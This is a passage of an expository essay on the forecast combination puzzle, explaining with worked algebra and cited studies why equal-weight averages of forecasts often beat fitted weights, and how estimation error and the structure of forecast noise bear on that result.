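# Why equal-weight forecast combination is hard to beat, and the evidence from deep-learning ensembles

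## Combining forecasts and the record of the equal-weight average

Forecast combination means making one forecast from several forecasts of the same quantity, such as next year's inflation rate or tomorrow's demand for electricity. The forecasts, or the people and models that produce them, are called the members of the combination. The simplest method is to take their plain average, which gives each of m members the weight 1/m. Statisticians have proposed many refinements, most of which use past forecasts and outcomes to give some members more weight than others. These fitted weights often do no better than the plain average, even though they use information that it ignores, and economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

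People were combining estimates long before researchers identified the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) begins its history with Francis Galton, who in 1906 visited a competition for judging the weight of an ox and observed that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the true weight. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) goes back further, to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1818 derived a formula for combining two estimates of the same unknown quantity. Laplace judged the formula unusable because it required knowing how the errors were distributed, which nobody knew, and much of the modern literature is about the same difficulty.

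The members of a combination can come from several sources. Central banks and newsletters survey professional forecasters and publish the mean of the answers. A statistician can also run several models on the same data, each with different assumptions about trends and seasons. In machine learning, the members are often copies of a single neural network, a model with a very large number of parameters that a computer tunes on examples. Training starts from random parameter values, so two copies with the same design and data end up with different parameters and give somewhat different forecasts. A deep ensemble combines a set of such copies, usually with equal weights. Experts disagree because they have different information, and statistical models disagree because they make different assumptions. The copies in a deep ensemble disagree mostly by chance, which affects whether there is reason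 to give any one of them extra weight.

### How forecasts are scored

The error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast. A forecaster's bias is the average error, and the variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that bias. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors, equals the bias squared plus the variance. A forecaster who is too low by 1 and then by 3 has a bias of 2, a variance of 1 and a mean squared error of 5.

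Combining forecasts also involves the covariance of two members' errors, which is the average product of the errors after subtracting each member's bias. It is positive when the two members tend to miss in the same direction at the same time. Dividing the covariance by the product of the square roots of the two variances gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

All of this applies to point forecasts, which are single numbers, but many neural networks forecast a whole probability distribution or several of its quantiles. The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below nine times in ten. Quantile loss scores such a forecast by weighting misses above and below it differently. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. If a utility forecasts the 90% quantile of demand as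 120 megawatts, the loss is 9 when demand is 130 and 1 when demand is 110. With these weights, a forecaster minimizes average loss over many occasions by reporting the true 90% quantile.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, rates the whole distribution at once. It is twice the average of the quantile loss over all levels between 0 and 1, and an equivalent formula is easier to compute by hand:

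CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E is the average over such draws. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast gives demand an even chance of being 98 or 102 megawatts, and demand turns out to be 102. A draw from the forecast is on average 2 away from the outcome, and two draws are on average 2 away from each other, so the CRPS is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. When a forecast puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 100 with certainty would score 2.

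A good score depends on both calibration and sharpness. A forecaster is calibrated if events occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast distribution, whatever the outcome. A 90% range of 95 to 105 megawatts is sharper than one of 80 to 120. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who combines distributions has to watch both properties. Combining distributions also requires choosing what to average, because averaging the members' probabilities (the linear pool) and averaging their quantiles (quantile averaging) give different results.

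### Why averaging helps at all

For point forecasts and squared error, the benefit of averaging follows from a short piece of algebra. Write f̄ for the average of the members' forecasts. The error of member i splits into two parts, the error of the average and the member's own distance from the average:

y − fᵢ = (y − f̄) + (f̄ − fᵢ)

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes, because the members' distances from their own average sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

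(y − f̄)² = average of (y − fᵢ)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three members forecast demand of 97, 100 and 103 megawatts, and the outcome is 102. Their errors are 5, 2 and −1, with squares 25, 4 and 1, which average to 10. The average forecast is 100, and the members differ from it by 3, 0 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The squared error of the average is therefore 10 − 6 = 4, which matches the square of its 2-megawatt error.

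The spread can never be negative, so on every occasion the average forecast does at least as well as its members do on average, whatever their biases or correlations. The size of the gain depends on correlation. Averaging members that always agree gains nothing, because they have no spread. When members scatter widely on both sides of the truth, their average can be good even if each member is poor.

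The guarantee applies to a typical member, meaning one picked at random, and not to the best member. In the example, the forecast of 103 missed by only 1 and comfortably beat the average, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

The algebra does not favour equal weights over unequal ones either. The same identity holds for any weights that sum to one, provided that the two averages on the right-hand side use those weights too. A combination with fitted weights therefore has its own guarantee, as long as none of the weights is negative. The equal-weight average beats the typical member as a matter of arithmetic, but whether it beats fitted weights is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one set of forecasters to another. Timmermann's *Forecast Combinations* reports two separate findings. Combinations have frequently beaten the single model that looked best in advance,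 which is a harder test than beating the typical member. Simple combinations that ignore the correlations between errors have also often beaten attempts to estimate the best weights, for reasons that, in Timmermann's words, "are poorly understood".

### The Bates and Granger problem

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, posed the modern form of the question of how best to weight forecasts. They combined two separate sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each to set the weights, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

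Suppose that both members are unbiased, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, and that these do not change over time. Give the first member the weight w and the second 1 − w. The weights sum to one, so the combination is unbiased too, and its error variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the optimal weight on the first member:

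w* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

If the two variances are equal, w* is one half whatever the covariance, and the plain average is optimal. If they differ, the more accurate member gets more weight. With variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 0.5, the optimal weight on the better member is 0.75, which gives the combination an error variance of 0.875. The plain average has a variance of 1, the same as the better member alone, so the optimal weight reduces the variance by an eighth. A fitted weight improves on the plain average only if it falls between 0.5 and 1, and does worse outside that range.

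Covariance between the members' errors can push the optimal weights below 0 or above 1. If the covariance in the same example rises to 1.2, the weights become about 1.33 and −0.33. The formula then subtracts a third of the worse forecast to cancel errors that the two members share. The combined forecast can therefore lie outside the range of the members' forecasts, which a plain average never does.

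For more than two members the solution needs matrix notation. As Wang and colleagues recount, Newbold and Granger supplied this extension in 1974. Let Σ be the m × m table of error variances and covariances, and let **1** be a column of m ones. Then

w* = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

and the error variance of the combination is 1/(**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**). This variance is never larger than that of the best single member. It is never larger than that of the plain average either, because equal weights are among the candidates over which the formula optimises.

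In theory, optimal weights cannot do worse than equal weights, which makes the record of the equal-weight average puzzling. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate Σ, the covariance matrix of the forecast errors, from past errors, and this reduces accuracy in a way the plain average avoids. With ten members, Σ has 55 distinct entries. Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that the standard methods amount to regressing past outcomes on past forecasts, with the weights constrained to sum to one, and regression is about as well understood as any tool in statistics. Yet Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, observe that estimated optimal weights were already losing to simple averages in Bates and Granger's own paper.

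### The record

Twenty years after that paper, Clemen published an annotated bibliography of more than 200 items on combining forecasts, from forecasting, psychology, statistics and management science. Clemen judged the results virtually unanimous in favour of combining, and reported that the plain average had performed "best or almost best" in many studies.

The largest test in the review was the M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis organised and reported in 1982. The entrants applied a wide range of forecasting methods to 1,001 economic time series, and the organisers also scored two combinations. Both combinations did well against the individual methods across most types of series, and the plain average did better than the other. Newbold and Granger had found earlier that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and that forecasters did better to ignore the correlations.

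Some studies from the same years found fitted weights more accurate than equal weights. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, compared five procedures for estimating weights, and two were more accurate overall than the plain average of the same forecasting methods. Clemen also lists a 1985 study in which C. E. Agnew combined the Blue Chip panel's forecasts of the US economy, using a Bayesian rule to update the weights as results came in. The combined forecasts were more accurate than the panel's mean or median.

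Clemen presented the review as a catalogue and said it was not a critical assessment, so it doesn't count wins and losses or estimate how large the differences were. "Almost best" also implies that another method often came first. This may not matter much to a practitioner. If a different refined method comes first in each study, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be, the sensible choice is a method that is always near the top. The result is less satisfying for a theorist, and Clemen closed with the two questions that the field has worked on since: why the plain average does so well, and under what conditions other methods do better.

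Stock and Watson (2004) named the finding in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They forecast output growth in seven developed countries using quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Each model in the combination was small, using only past output growth and one predictor, such as an interest rate. The benchmark was an autoregression, which forecasts growth from its own past alone.

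On average, the individual members did worse than the autoregression, and a predictor that helped in one country or decade failed in the next. Combinations of them often did better than the autoregression. The identity above shows how this is possible, since members that fail at different times and in different directions have a large spread. Stock and Watson found that the most successful combinations, including the mean, were the least sensitive to recent performance, although with members this unstable one would expect tracking recent performance to help. They called this difficult to explain by the theory of combination in a stationary environment, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. In such an environment, past errors are a fair guide to future ones, so schemes that use them should forecast better.

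Stock and Watson's members were models that the researchers had built themselves. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, asked whether the result also holds for people. Their data came from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which every quarter collects forecasts for the euro area and reports their plain average as its headline figure. They ran a broad set of alternatives against that average, for GDP growth, unemployment and inflation:

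- trimmed means, which drop the most extreme forecasts
- principal components, which extract the common movement in the panel
- weights based on each forecaster's past accuracy
- least-squares estimates of the optimal weights
- Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls fitted weights part of the way back towards a prior guess

For GDP growth and unemployment only a few of the schemes beat the plain average. For inflation the evidence of improvement was stronger.

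Kenny (2010), in the European Central Bank's *Research Bulletin*, reports the results for growth and inflation in more detail. The test covered forecasts one and two years ahead, from the first quarter of 2004 to the third quarter of 2008, so it excluded the quarters most affected by the financial crisis. Kenny showed only the best-performing version of each family of schemes, which favors the alternatives to equal weighting. Even so, their gains for GDP growth were small. Following whichever forecaster had the best recent record made the one-year growth forecasts notably worse.

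Inflation was different for two reasons. The plain average had persistently underestimated inflation over these years, and averaging cannot remove a bias that most forecasters share. The alternative schemes gave less biased forecasts. The ranking of forecasters was also steadier for inflation than for growth, so past accuracy better predicted future accuracy. This is the clearest case in the older literature of fitted weights beating the plain average for reasons that someone could have stated in advance.

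A test period of 19 quarters is short, and a researcher who tries many schemes on it will find some that beat the average by luck. White's reality check corrects for this by testing whether the best scheme wins by more than luck would produce among so many candidates. In the working paper, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, Kenny, Genre and colleagues (2010) reported that the improvement for inflation appeared significant even after such a correction. In the published version, however, Genre and colleagues warned against assuming that the improvements would persist. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, note that the advantage over the plain average became hard to detect once the data included a period of financial crisis, which may partly explain the added caution.

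During the crisis, every combination missed both the timing and the depth of the collapse in output. Optimised weights came slightly closer than the average for the second and third quarters of 2009, which Kenny attributes to their freedom to go outside the range of the members' forecasts. The performance of fitted weights depends a good deal on how they are fitted. Using the same survey, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone found in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* that optimal weights are viable even with many forecasters, provided that the weights are positive and sum to one.

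In more recent contests, the plain average has been competitive but has not come first. In the M4 competition, a successor to the 1982 contest, an equal-weight combination placed third for yearly series, according to Wang and colleagues. Qian and colleagues interpret the M4 results as evidence that some other combination methods can do better and that the plain average is a good benchmark.

The equal-weight average's reputation for robustness may not extend to pools with very poor members, since it gives one such member in a pool of five a fifth of the weight. Stock and Watson screened their models before combining them, and a professional forecaster presumably discards several bad models before answering a survey, so the pools in these studies contain few very poor members.

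Elliott and Liao compared the plain average with estimated optimal weights, using real GDP forecasts from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019. They tested all 6,648 groups of three people who had made forecasts for more than 40 of the same periods. On the data used to fit them, the fitted weights beat the average in every group, as least squares guarantees. On other data, the plain average won in about half of the groups, even though each group had only three members and a fairly long shared history. The groups overlap heavily because the same people recur in many of them, so this is much less evidence than 6,648 separate trials would be.

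## The view that estimation error defeats fitted weights

In Elliott and Liao's groups of three forecasters, fitted weights no longer had a reliable advantage outside the data used to fit them. Most economists attribute this to estimation error. A limited record of past errors gives only rough estimates of the variances and covariances, so the fitted weights miss the optimal ones and the combined forecast gets worse. The plain average avoids this loss of accuracy but gives up whatever the optimal weights would have gained. Fitted weights beat the average only when that gain is larger than the accuracy lost to estimation error.

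### The cost of estimating the weights

For two members, the cost follows from a short regression argument. Let f₁ and f₂ be the forecasts, y the outcome, and d = f₁ − f₂ the difference between the forecasts. With weight w on the first member, the error of the combination is

y − wf₁ − (1 − w)f₂ = (y − f₂) − wd

Choosing w to minimise the average squared error is therefore an ordinary one-coefficient regression of the second member's error on d. Let u be the error under the optimal weight w*, with variance V*. This error is uncorrelated with d, because otherwise a different weight would give a lower average squared error.

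With T past observations, least squares gives a fitted weight ŵ that misses w* by a random amount. If D is the average of d², the textbook formula for the variance of a regression coefficient gives

var(ŵ) ≈ V* / (T × D)

When the forecaster applies ŵ to the next period, the error is u − (ŵ − w*)d. Its mean squared error is

V* + var(ŵ) × D ≈ V* + V*/T = V*(1 + 1/T)

The disagreement D between the members cancels out of the error added by estimating the weight, because larger disagreement lets the data determine the weight more precisely but also makes a given mistake in the weight more harmful. When the members nearly agree, the fitted weight can be far off with little effect on the combined forecast.

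With m members the regression has m − 1 coefficients, because the last weight follows from the others. The differences between the forecasts can be rearranged into m − 1 uncorrelated variables, and the argument above then applies to each coefficient separately. Each one costs V*/T, so the expected mean squared error is

V*(1 + (m − 1)/T)

Elliott and Liao describe this as the best case for least squares. It assumes that the members are unbiased, the covariance matrix stays constant and errors in one period do not carry over to the next. Estimating the weights usually adds more forecast error when these conditions fail, for instance when the optimal weights drift.

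The formula also understates the penalty in small samples. For normally distributed errors, the exact penalty is (m − 1)/(T − m). Elliott and Liao ran simulations with T = 100 in which they drew the correlations between members at random. With eight members, the optimal weights had an average mean squared error of 1.385. For fitted weights, the approximate formula predicts 1.482 and the exact one predicts 1.490, which matches the simulated figure. The plain average had an error of 1.407, so it beat the fitted weights even with 100 observations. The two formulas differ most when T is not much larger than m. For 20 members and 40 observations, the approximate penalty is 48% and the exact one is 95%.

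### When fitting pays

Write V̄ for the mean squared error of the plain average. Fitted weights have the lower expected error when

(V̄ − V*) / V* > (m − 1)/T

The left-hand side is the relative gain from optimal weights, and the right-hand side is the relative cost of estimating them.

In the earlier example of two members with error variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 0.5, the optimal weight of 0.75 lowers the mean squared error from 1.000 to 0.875. The relative gain is 0.125/0.875, or one seventh, so fitted weights beat equal weights after about 7 observations (9 by the exact formula). A forecaster with a few years of quarterly results should therefore fit the weights.

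If the second variance is 1.2 instead of 2, the optimal weight becomes 0.583 and lowers the mean squared error only from 0.800 to 0.792. The relative gain is 1/95, so a fitted weight can be expected to beat the plain average only after about 95 observations, or nearly 24 years of quarterly forecasts. A forecaster who fits the weight after 20 observations can expect an error of about 0.831. That is 0.031 worse than the plain average, while even the optimal weight would be only 0.008 better.

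The examples differ so much because the gain from using the optimal weight depends on the square of its distance from one half. For two members the gain is D(w* − ½)², and error in estimating the weight reduces it by D × var(ŵ). Fitting therefore helps when the standard error of the fitted weight is smaller than the optimal weight's distance from one half. After 30 observations, the standard error is about 0.12 in the first example, where the distance is 0.25, and about 0.15 in the second, where the distance is 0.083.

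Wang and colleagues report that Blanc and Setzer (2020) explained the success of equal weights as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased in the sense that they miss the optimum by the same amount every time, while fitted weights vary around it from sample to sample. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later*, observes that competing forecasts often have similar error variances, in which case the squared bias from equal weights is smaller than the variance from estimation.

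Fitting weights is less worthwhile when outcomes are hard to predict, because the penalty is proportional to the whole error, including the part nobody could have foreseen. Suppose unforeseeable shocks add 1 to both variances and to the covariance in the first example. The optimal weight is still 0.75 and the gain is still 0.125, but V* rises from 0.875 to 1.875, so the break-even point rises from 7 observations to 15.

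Large panels need far more data. With 20 members and a possible gain of 5%, the break-even condition is 19/T = 0.05, so fitted weights beat equal weights only after about 380 observations. That is 95 years of quarterly forecasts or almost 32 years of monthly ones. An electricity company that forecasts demand every hour collects 380 outcomes in 16 days. However, successive hourly errors resemble each other, so they carry less information than 380 independent ones.

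A better estimator than least squares can reduce the extra error in particular cases, for example by pulling the weights towards equality. Qian and colleagues draw on a 2004 result by Yuhong Yang that limits how well any method can do without assumptions about the forecasts. In the worst case, a method that aims for the best weights adds error of order m log(1 + T/m)/T once T exceeds m². A method that aims only to match the best single member adds error of order log(m)/T. For 20 members and 500 observations, these expressions are about 0.13 and 0.006. They leave out constants, so the figures only indicate how much faster the first error grows as members are added. A forecaster who suspects that one member is about as good as any combination should therefore not try to estimate the optimal weights.

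### Smith and Wallis

Estimation error is easiest to isolate when the optimal weights are equal, because fitted weights then have nothing to gain and any loss is due to estimation. Smith and Wallis (2009) built their formal account on this case in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. As Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) restate it in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, the mean squared error of the fitted combination exceeds that of the plain average by approximately the average squared distance between the two combined forecasts. For two members, that distance is (ŵ − ½)d, where ŵ is the fitted weight on the first member and d is the difference between the members' forecasts. Its square cannot be negative, so the plain average has the lower error.

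Smith and Wallis supported the argument with a small Monte Carlo study. They repeatedly simulated series in which each value depends on the previous two, and combined two forecasts that each used only one of those values. The fitted weight varied so much from sample to sample that, according to Qian and colleagues, it was often further from the true optimum than equal weights.

Smith and Wallis also re-examined a 2003 study by Stock and Watson of how leading indicators had performed as forecasts during the 2001 recession. When many forecasts are combined, each has a very small weight in the plain average, and Smith and Wallis argued that the average then has a small bias but avoids a larger estimation variance. In Stock and Watson's example, however, the average's advantage was too small to matter in practice.

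Later authors describe the size of the effect differently. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, write that Smith and Wallis showed the effect of estimation error can be large, whereas Frazier and colleagues quote Smith and Wallis as calling it "not large". The algebra above reconciles the two descriptions. Suppose two members' errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, and the forecaster has 30 observations. The standard error of the fitted weight is then about 0.40, so a fitted weight of 0.1 or 0.9 would be unremarkable when the right weight is 0.5. But because the members nearly agree, the combined forecast loses only about one part in 30, or 3%. That small loss is still enough to put the plain average ahead if unequal weights offer no gain.

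Smith and Wallis recommended that anyone who does fit weights should ignore the covariances. Each member then gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its own past mean squared error:

wᵢ = (1/σ̂ᵢ²) / (1/σ̂₁² + … + 1/σ̂ₘ²)

where σ̂ᵢ² is member i's past mean squared error. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, trace this rule back to Bates and Granger. It needs m estimates instead of the m(m + 1)/2 in the full covariance matrix, and it never gives a negative weight.

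Ignoring the covariance raises the error only slightly in the two examples above. In the first, the rule gives the better member a weight of 0.667 instead of 0.75, and with known variances the mean squared error would be 0.889, close to the optimum. In the second, the weight is 0.545 instead of 0.583, and the error would be 0.793 instead of 0.792.

Ignoring the covariance also makes the weights much steadier. For two members with equal variances, correlation ρ and normally distributed errors, it multiplies the variance of the fitted weight by (1 − ρ)² in large samples. The variance falls to a quarter at a correlation of 0.5 and to a hundredth at 0.9. In the example with 30 observations, the standard error drops from 0.40 to 0.04.

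Smith and Wallis's formal argument covers a narrow case. Frazier and colleagues point out that it applies to averages of unbiased point forecasts under squared error, ignores the need to estimate the members' own parameters, and assumes the optimal weight is exactly one half. The last assumption matters most here because it rules out any gain from fitting the weights that could offset the error in estimating them.

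### Treating the weights as random

Researchers usually derive the optimal weights as if they were fixed numbers, then estimate them from data. Claeskens and colleagues argued that the two steps should be considered together. Fitted weights depend on the sample and so are random, which changes both the mean and the variance of the combined forecast.

Let both members be unbiased forecasts of a fixed quantity μ. The combination can be written as f₂ + wd, and since the members are unbiased, d averages to zero. The mean of the combination is then

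E(f₂ + wd) = μ + E(wd) = μ + cov(w, d)

The combination is biased whenever the weight is correlated with the difference between the forecasts. Suppose the first forecast is equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below the second, and its fitted weight is 0.6 when it is above and 0.4 when it is below. The combination is then too high by (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2)/2 = 0.2 on average, although neither forecast is biased. Such a correlation can arise because forecasters typically estimate the weights and the individual forecasts from the same data. Adding a constant to the combination removes the bias.

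For the variance, split the weight into its mean w̄ and its random deviation from that mean. The error of the combination is then the error it would have with the fixed weight w̄, plus the deviation multiplied by d. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, these two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

w̄²σ₁² + (1 − w̄)²σ₂² + 2w̄(1 − w̄)σ₁₂ + var(w) × var(d)

The first three terms are Bates and Granger's formula. The fourth is the error added by estimating the weights, and for weights fitted by least squares it equals V*/T, the penalty derived above. When the weights and forecasts are not independent, further terms appear, and if their joint distribution is skewed, even the best value of w̄ changes. The usual guarantee that the optimal combination is at least as good as its best member no longer holds.

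Claeskens and colleagues then reran one of Smith and Wallis's simulations a million times for each setting, estimating the weights from 30 observations. Each value of the series equals φ₁ times the previous value plus φ₂ times the one before that, plus noise. The first member forecasts from the latest value and the second from the one before it. Both members use the true parameters, so any estimation error comes from the weights alone. The table gives the error variance of each combination for five of their settings. The bias was negligible in all five.

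| φ₁, φ₂ | Average fitted weight on first member | Plain average | Weights that ignore covariance | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.54 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5, −0.6 | 0.34 | 1.312 | 1.310 | 1.349 |
| 0.5, −0.7 | 0.27 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 0.19 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |
| 0.5, −0.1 | 0.95 | 1.077 | 1.068 | 1.049 |

(The second column refers to the estimated optimal weights.)

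In the first setting the members are equally accurate, so the plain average is optimal. The estimated weights do 3.5% worse, close to the predicted 1/30. With φ₂ at −0.7, the gain from optimal weights and the loss from estimating them are almost exactly equal, even though the fitted weight averages 0.27. With φ₂ at −0.9, the second member is much better than the first, and fitting reduces the error variance by about 16%.

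In the table, weights that ignore the covariance are never much worse than the plain average, and they keep most of the available gain in every setting but the last. The series in that setting depends almost entirely on its latest value, so the second member adds nearly nothing to the first. This can be seen from the covariance but not from the individual error variances, because the second member is only moderately worse on its own. A forecaster who ignores the covariance therefore gives the second member too much weight.

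Researchers now apply the same algebra to neural networks. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) combine the forecasts of pretrained networks with corrections to those forecasts. They cite the term var(w) × var(d) as their reason for adjusting non-negative weights step by step as losses come in, rather than estimating the optimal weights. They also cite a 2023 result by Radchenko and colleagues that, for members of similar accuracy, the variance of the estimated weight grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ²) as the correlation ρ rises. From this they infer that the whole term is large when members are highly correlated. For two members and least squares, however, var(d) falls as var(w) grows, and their product remains V*/T. High correlation makes the weights erratic, but does not by itself cause a large loss of accuracy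 while the covariance matrix stays the same.

### Errors in measuring accuracy

Estimation error also affects comparisons between weighting methods. The mean squared error that a researcher reports is itself an estimate, because it is an average over a limited number of outcomes. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, argued that this also contributes to the puzzle, since the plain average can appear better than a more accurate method.

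They simulated a series and compared the plain average of two crude forecasts with several rivals, scoring them on between 5 and 500 outcomes. One rival was the forecast from the true model that generated the data, which no other forecast can beat in the long run. The plain average had a lower measured error than the true model's forecast in more than 40% of the runs with only 5 outcomes, and in none of the runs with 500.

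The same simulations separate the noise in scoring from the error in the weights. The plain average appeared to beat the true optimal weights, which involve no estimation, in about a third of the runs scored on 5 outcomes and in none of those scored on 500. It still beat weights fitted to 10 observations in 15% of the runs scored on 500 outcomes. Those wins were due to poorly estimated weights and not to poor scoring, because they disappeared when Chan and Pauwels increased the fitting sample to 100 observations.

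Noise in scoring helps to explain why studies of similar data reach different conclusions. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the plain average has been hard to beat over decades and across many datasets. That pattern needs a cause that favours the plain average, whereas noise should favour fitted weights just as often. In these simulations, the plain average had the lower measured error in at most half of the runs against each rival, however few outcomes there were.

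### Why the possible gain must be small

Elliott and Liao object that a regression with few coefficients normally works well, so estimation error cannot be the whole explanation. Combining two members requires one coefficient, and combining three requires two. With 40 observations, the penalties from estimation error are 2.5% and 5%, and few economists would hesitate to run a regression with two coefficients on that much data. If optimal weights offered a gain of 20%, fitted weights would easily beat the plain average. Estimation error can therefore explain the plain average's performance in small groups only if optimal weights usually offer a gain of no more than a few per cent.

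The objection has less force for large panels. Fitting unrestricted optimal weights to 73 members over the 164 quarters of Stock and Watson's data would carry an estimation penalty of at least 44%, and few forecasters would expect a gain that large. But many schemes that lose to the plain average require estimating far less than a full covariance matrix, so their penalty is smaller.

Two sets of simulations by Elliott and Liao show that, for small groups, whether fitted weights beat the plain average depends heavily on the possible gain from weighting. Both sets used four members with equal error variances, non-negative correlations drawn at random and 100 observations for fitting. The first set kept only cases with no negative optimal weights. The plain average had a mean squared error of 1.535, and the fitted weights did worse at 1.559. The second set allowed negative optimal weights, and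 the fitted weights did better than the plain average, with an error of 1.520 compared with 1.578. Having to estimate the weights raised the mean squared error by about 3% in both sets, but the possible gain was 1.5% in the first and 7% in the second.

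## The view that unequal weights have little to offer

After raising their objection, Elliott and Liao calculated how much a forecaster could gain by knowing the optimal weights exactly, with no estimation error. The gain is usually a few per cent when the members have similar accuracy and make similar mistakes. That figure depends on assumptions about the members, and some of those assumptions are better supported than others.

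### Forecasts as a common target plus noise

Elliott and Liao split the outcome y into two parts. One is μ, the best forecast that anyone could make by pooling all the information the forecasters have. The other is a shock, ε, that nobody could have foreseen. No forecaster has all the information or the correct model, so member i reports μ plus some noise:

y = μ + ε

fᵢ = μ + vᵢ

The member's error is ε − vᵢ. The shock ε is the same for every member, while the noise vᵢ differs. The noise is uncorrelated with the shock, because otherwise the forecasts would help predict part of the shock, and that part would belong to μ.

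When the weights sum to one, the shock passes into the combined error in full, whatever the weights are. Let s² be the variance of the shock and S the m × m table of variances and covariances of the noise. The plain average has a mean squared error of

s² + (sum of all entries of S) / m²

and the optimal weights bring this down to

s² + 1/(**1**′S⁻¹**1**)

Weighting can therefore reduce only the noise. If the shock has a variance of 1 and the noise in the plain average has a variance of 0.1, the plain average's mean squared error is only 10% higher than it would be with weights that removed all the noise.

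### When equal weights are exactly optimal

Equal weights are optimal if moving a little weight from one member to another never lowers the error. Whether it does depends on the covariance between each member's noise and the noise in the plain average, which is the sum of the member's row in S, divided by m. If one member has a smaller row sum than another, moving a little weight from the other member to it lowers the error. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, an early version of the work with Liao, showed that equal weights are optimal if and only if all the row sums are equal.

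Economists already knew the special case in which all members have the same variance and all pairs the same covariance. The general condition allows much more variety. Elliott and Liao give this example for four members, here labelled A to D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ |
| B | r₁ | 1 | r₁ | r₂ |
| C | r₂ | r₁ | 1 | r₁ |
| D | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ | 1 |

Every row sums to 1 + 2r₁ + r₂. Suppose that r₁ is 0.2 and r₂ is 0.8, so that A and C are highly correlated, as are B and D, but the correlation between the two pairs is low. The row sums are all 2.2, so the plain average is optimal, with a noise variance of 2.2/4 = 0.55. Unequal weights don't improve on it, even though the forecasts fall into two distinct pairs, because the plain average already gives each pair half of the weight.

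The variances can differ too. Suppose A and B each have a noise variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.6, while C has a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.1 with each of them. All three rows of the covariance matrix sum to 1.7, because C's lower covariance with the others offsets its higher variance.

In real data, the row sums would be exactly equal only by coincidence, but the plain average can still do well when they are roughly equal. Its extra mean squared error is the average squared distance between its forecast and the optimally weighted one, so small departures from equality add very little error.

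### What the survey forecasters have in common

To see what S looks like in practice, Elliott and Liao returned to the GDP forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. This time they took all pairs of forecasters with at least 40 periods in common and estimated the variances and correlation of their noise. Because μ can't be observed, they approximated it with an autoregression that predicts each value from the one before.

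The noise was positively correlated in every pair, usually strongly, with correlations from about 0.4 to nearly 1. The two forecasters in a pair also tended to have similar variances. Elliott's earlier paper found much the same in the raw forecast errors since 1980, where only one of 1,229 pairs had a negative correlation.

There are good reasons to expect this pattern. Forecasters study much the same statistics and use similar methods, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, their forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the outcome. Forecasters with poor records probably stop taking part, and the standard advice is to drop those who remain from a combination.

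But the estimates probably exaggerate the similarity. Professional forecasters know things the autoregression leaves out, such as the latest employment figures. Anything the autoregression misses about μ enters every forecaster's estimated noise, which raises the estimated correlations and makes the variances look more alike than they are. Raw forecast errors have a similar problem because they contain the common shock. If the shock has a variance of 16 and each member has independent noise with a variance of 1, the members' errors have a correlation of 16/17, or 0.94.

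### The worst case for averaging

According to the survey, Elliott and Liao assumed that all members have the same noise variance, that no two have negatively correlated noise, and that no optimal weight is negative. Under these assumptions, they looked for the matrix S that makes the plain average lose the most.

In the worst case, a few useful members have uncorrelated noise and the rest are redundant. With k useful members, each redundant member has a correlation of 1/k with each useful one, and the redundant members are almost identical to one another. The optimal combination averages the useful members and drops the redundant ones, because a redundant member's forecast is in effect the average of the useful forecasts with extra noise added.

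Suppose that A and B have uncorrelated noise with a variance of 1. C and D also have a noise variance of 1, are nearly identical, and each have a correlation of 0.5 with A and with B. The entries of S add up as follows:

- A and B contribute 2, from their variances.
- C and D contribute 4, from their variances and the covariance between them, which counts twice.
- The four covariances between the two pairs contribute 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4.

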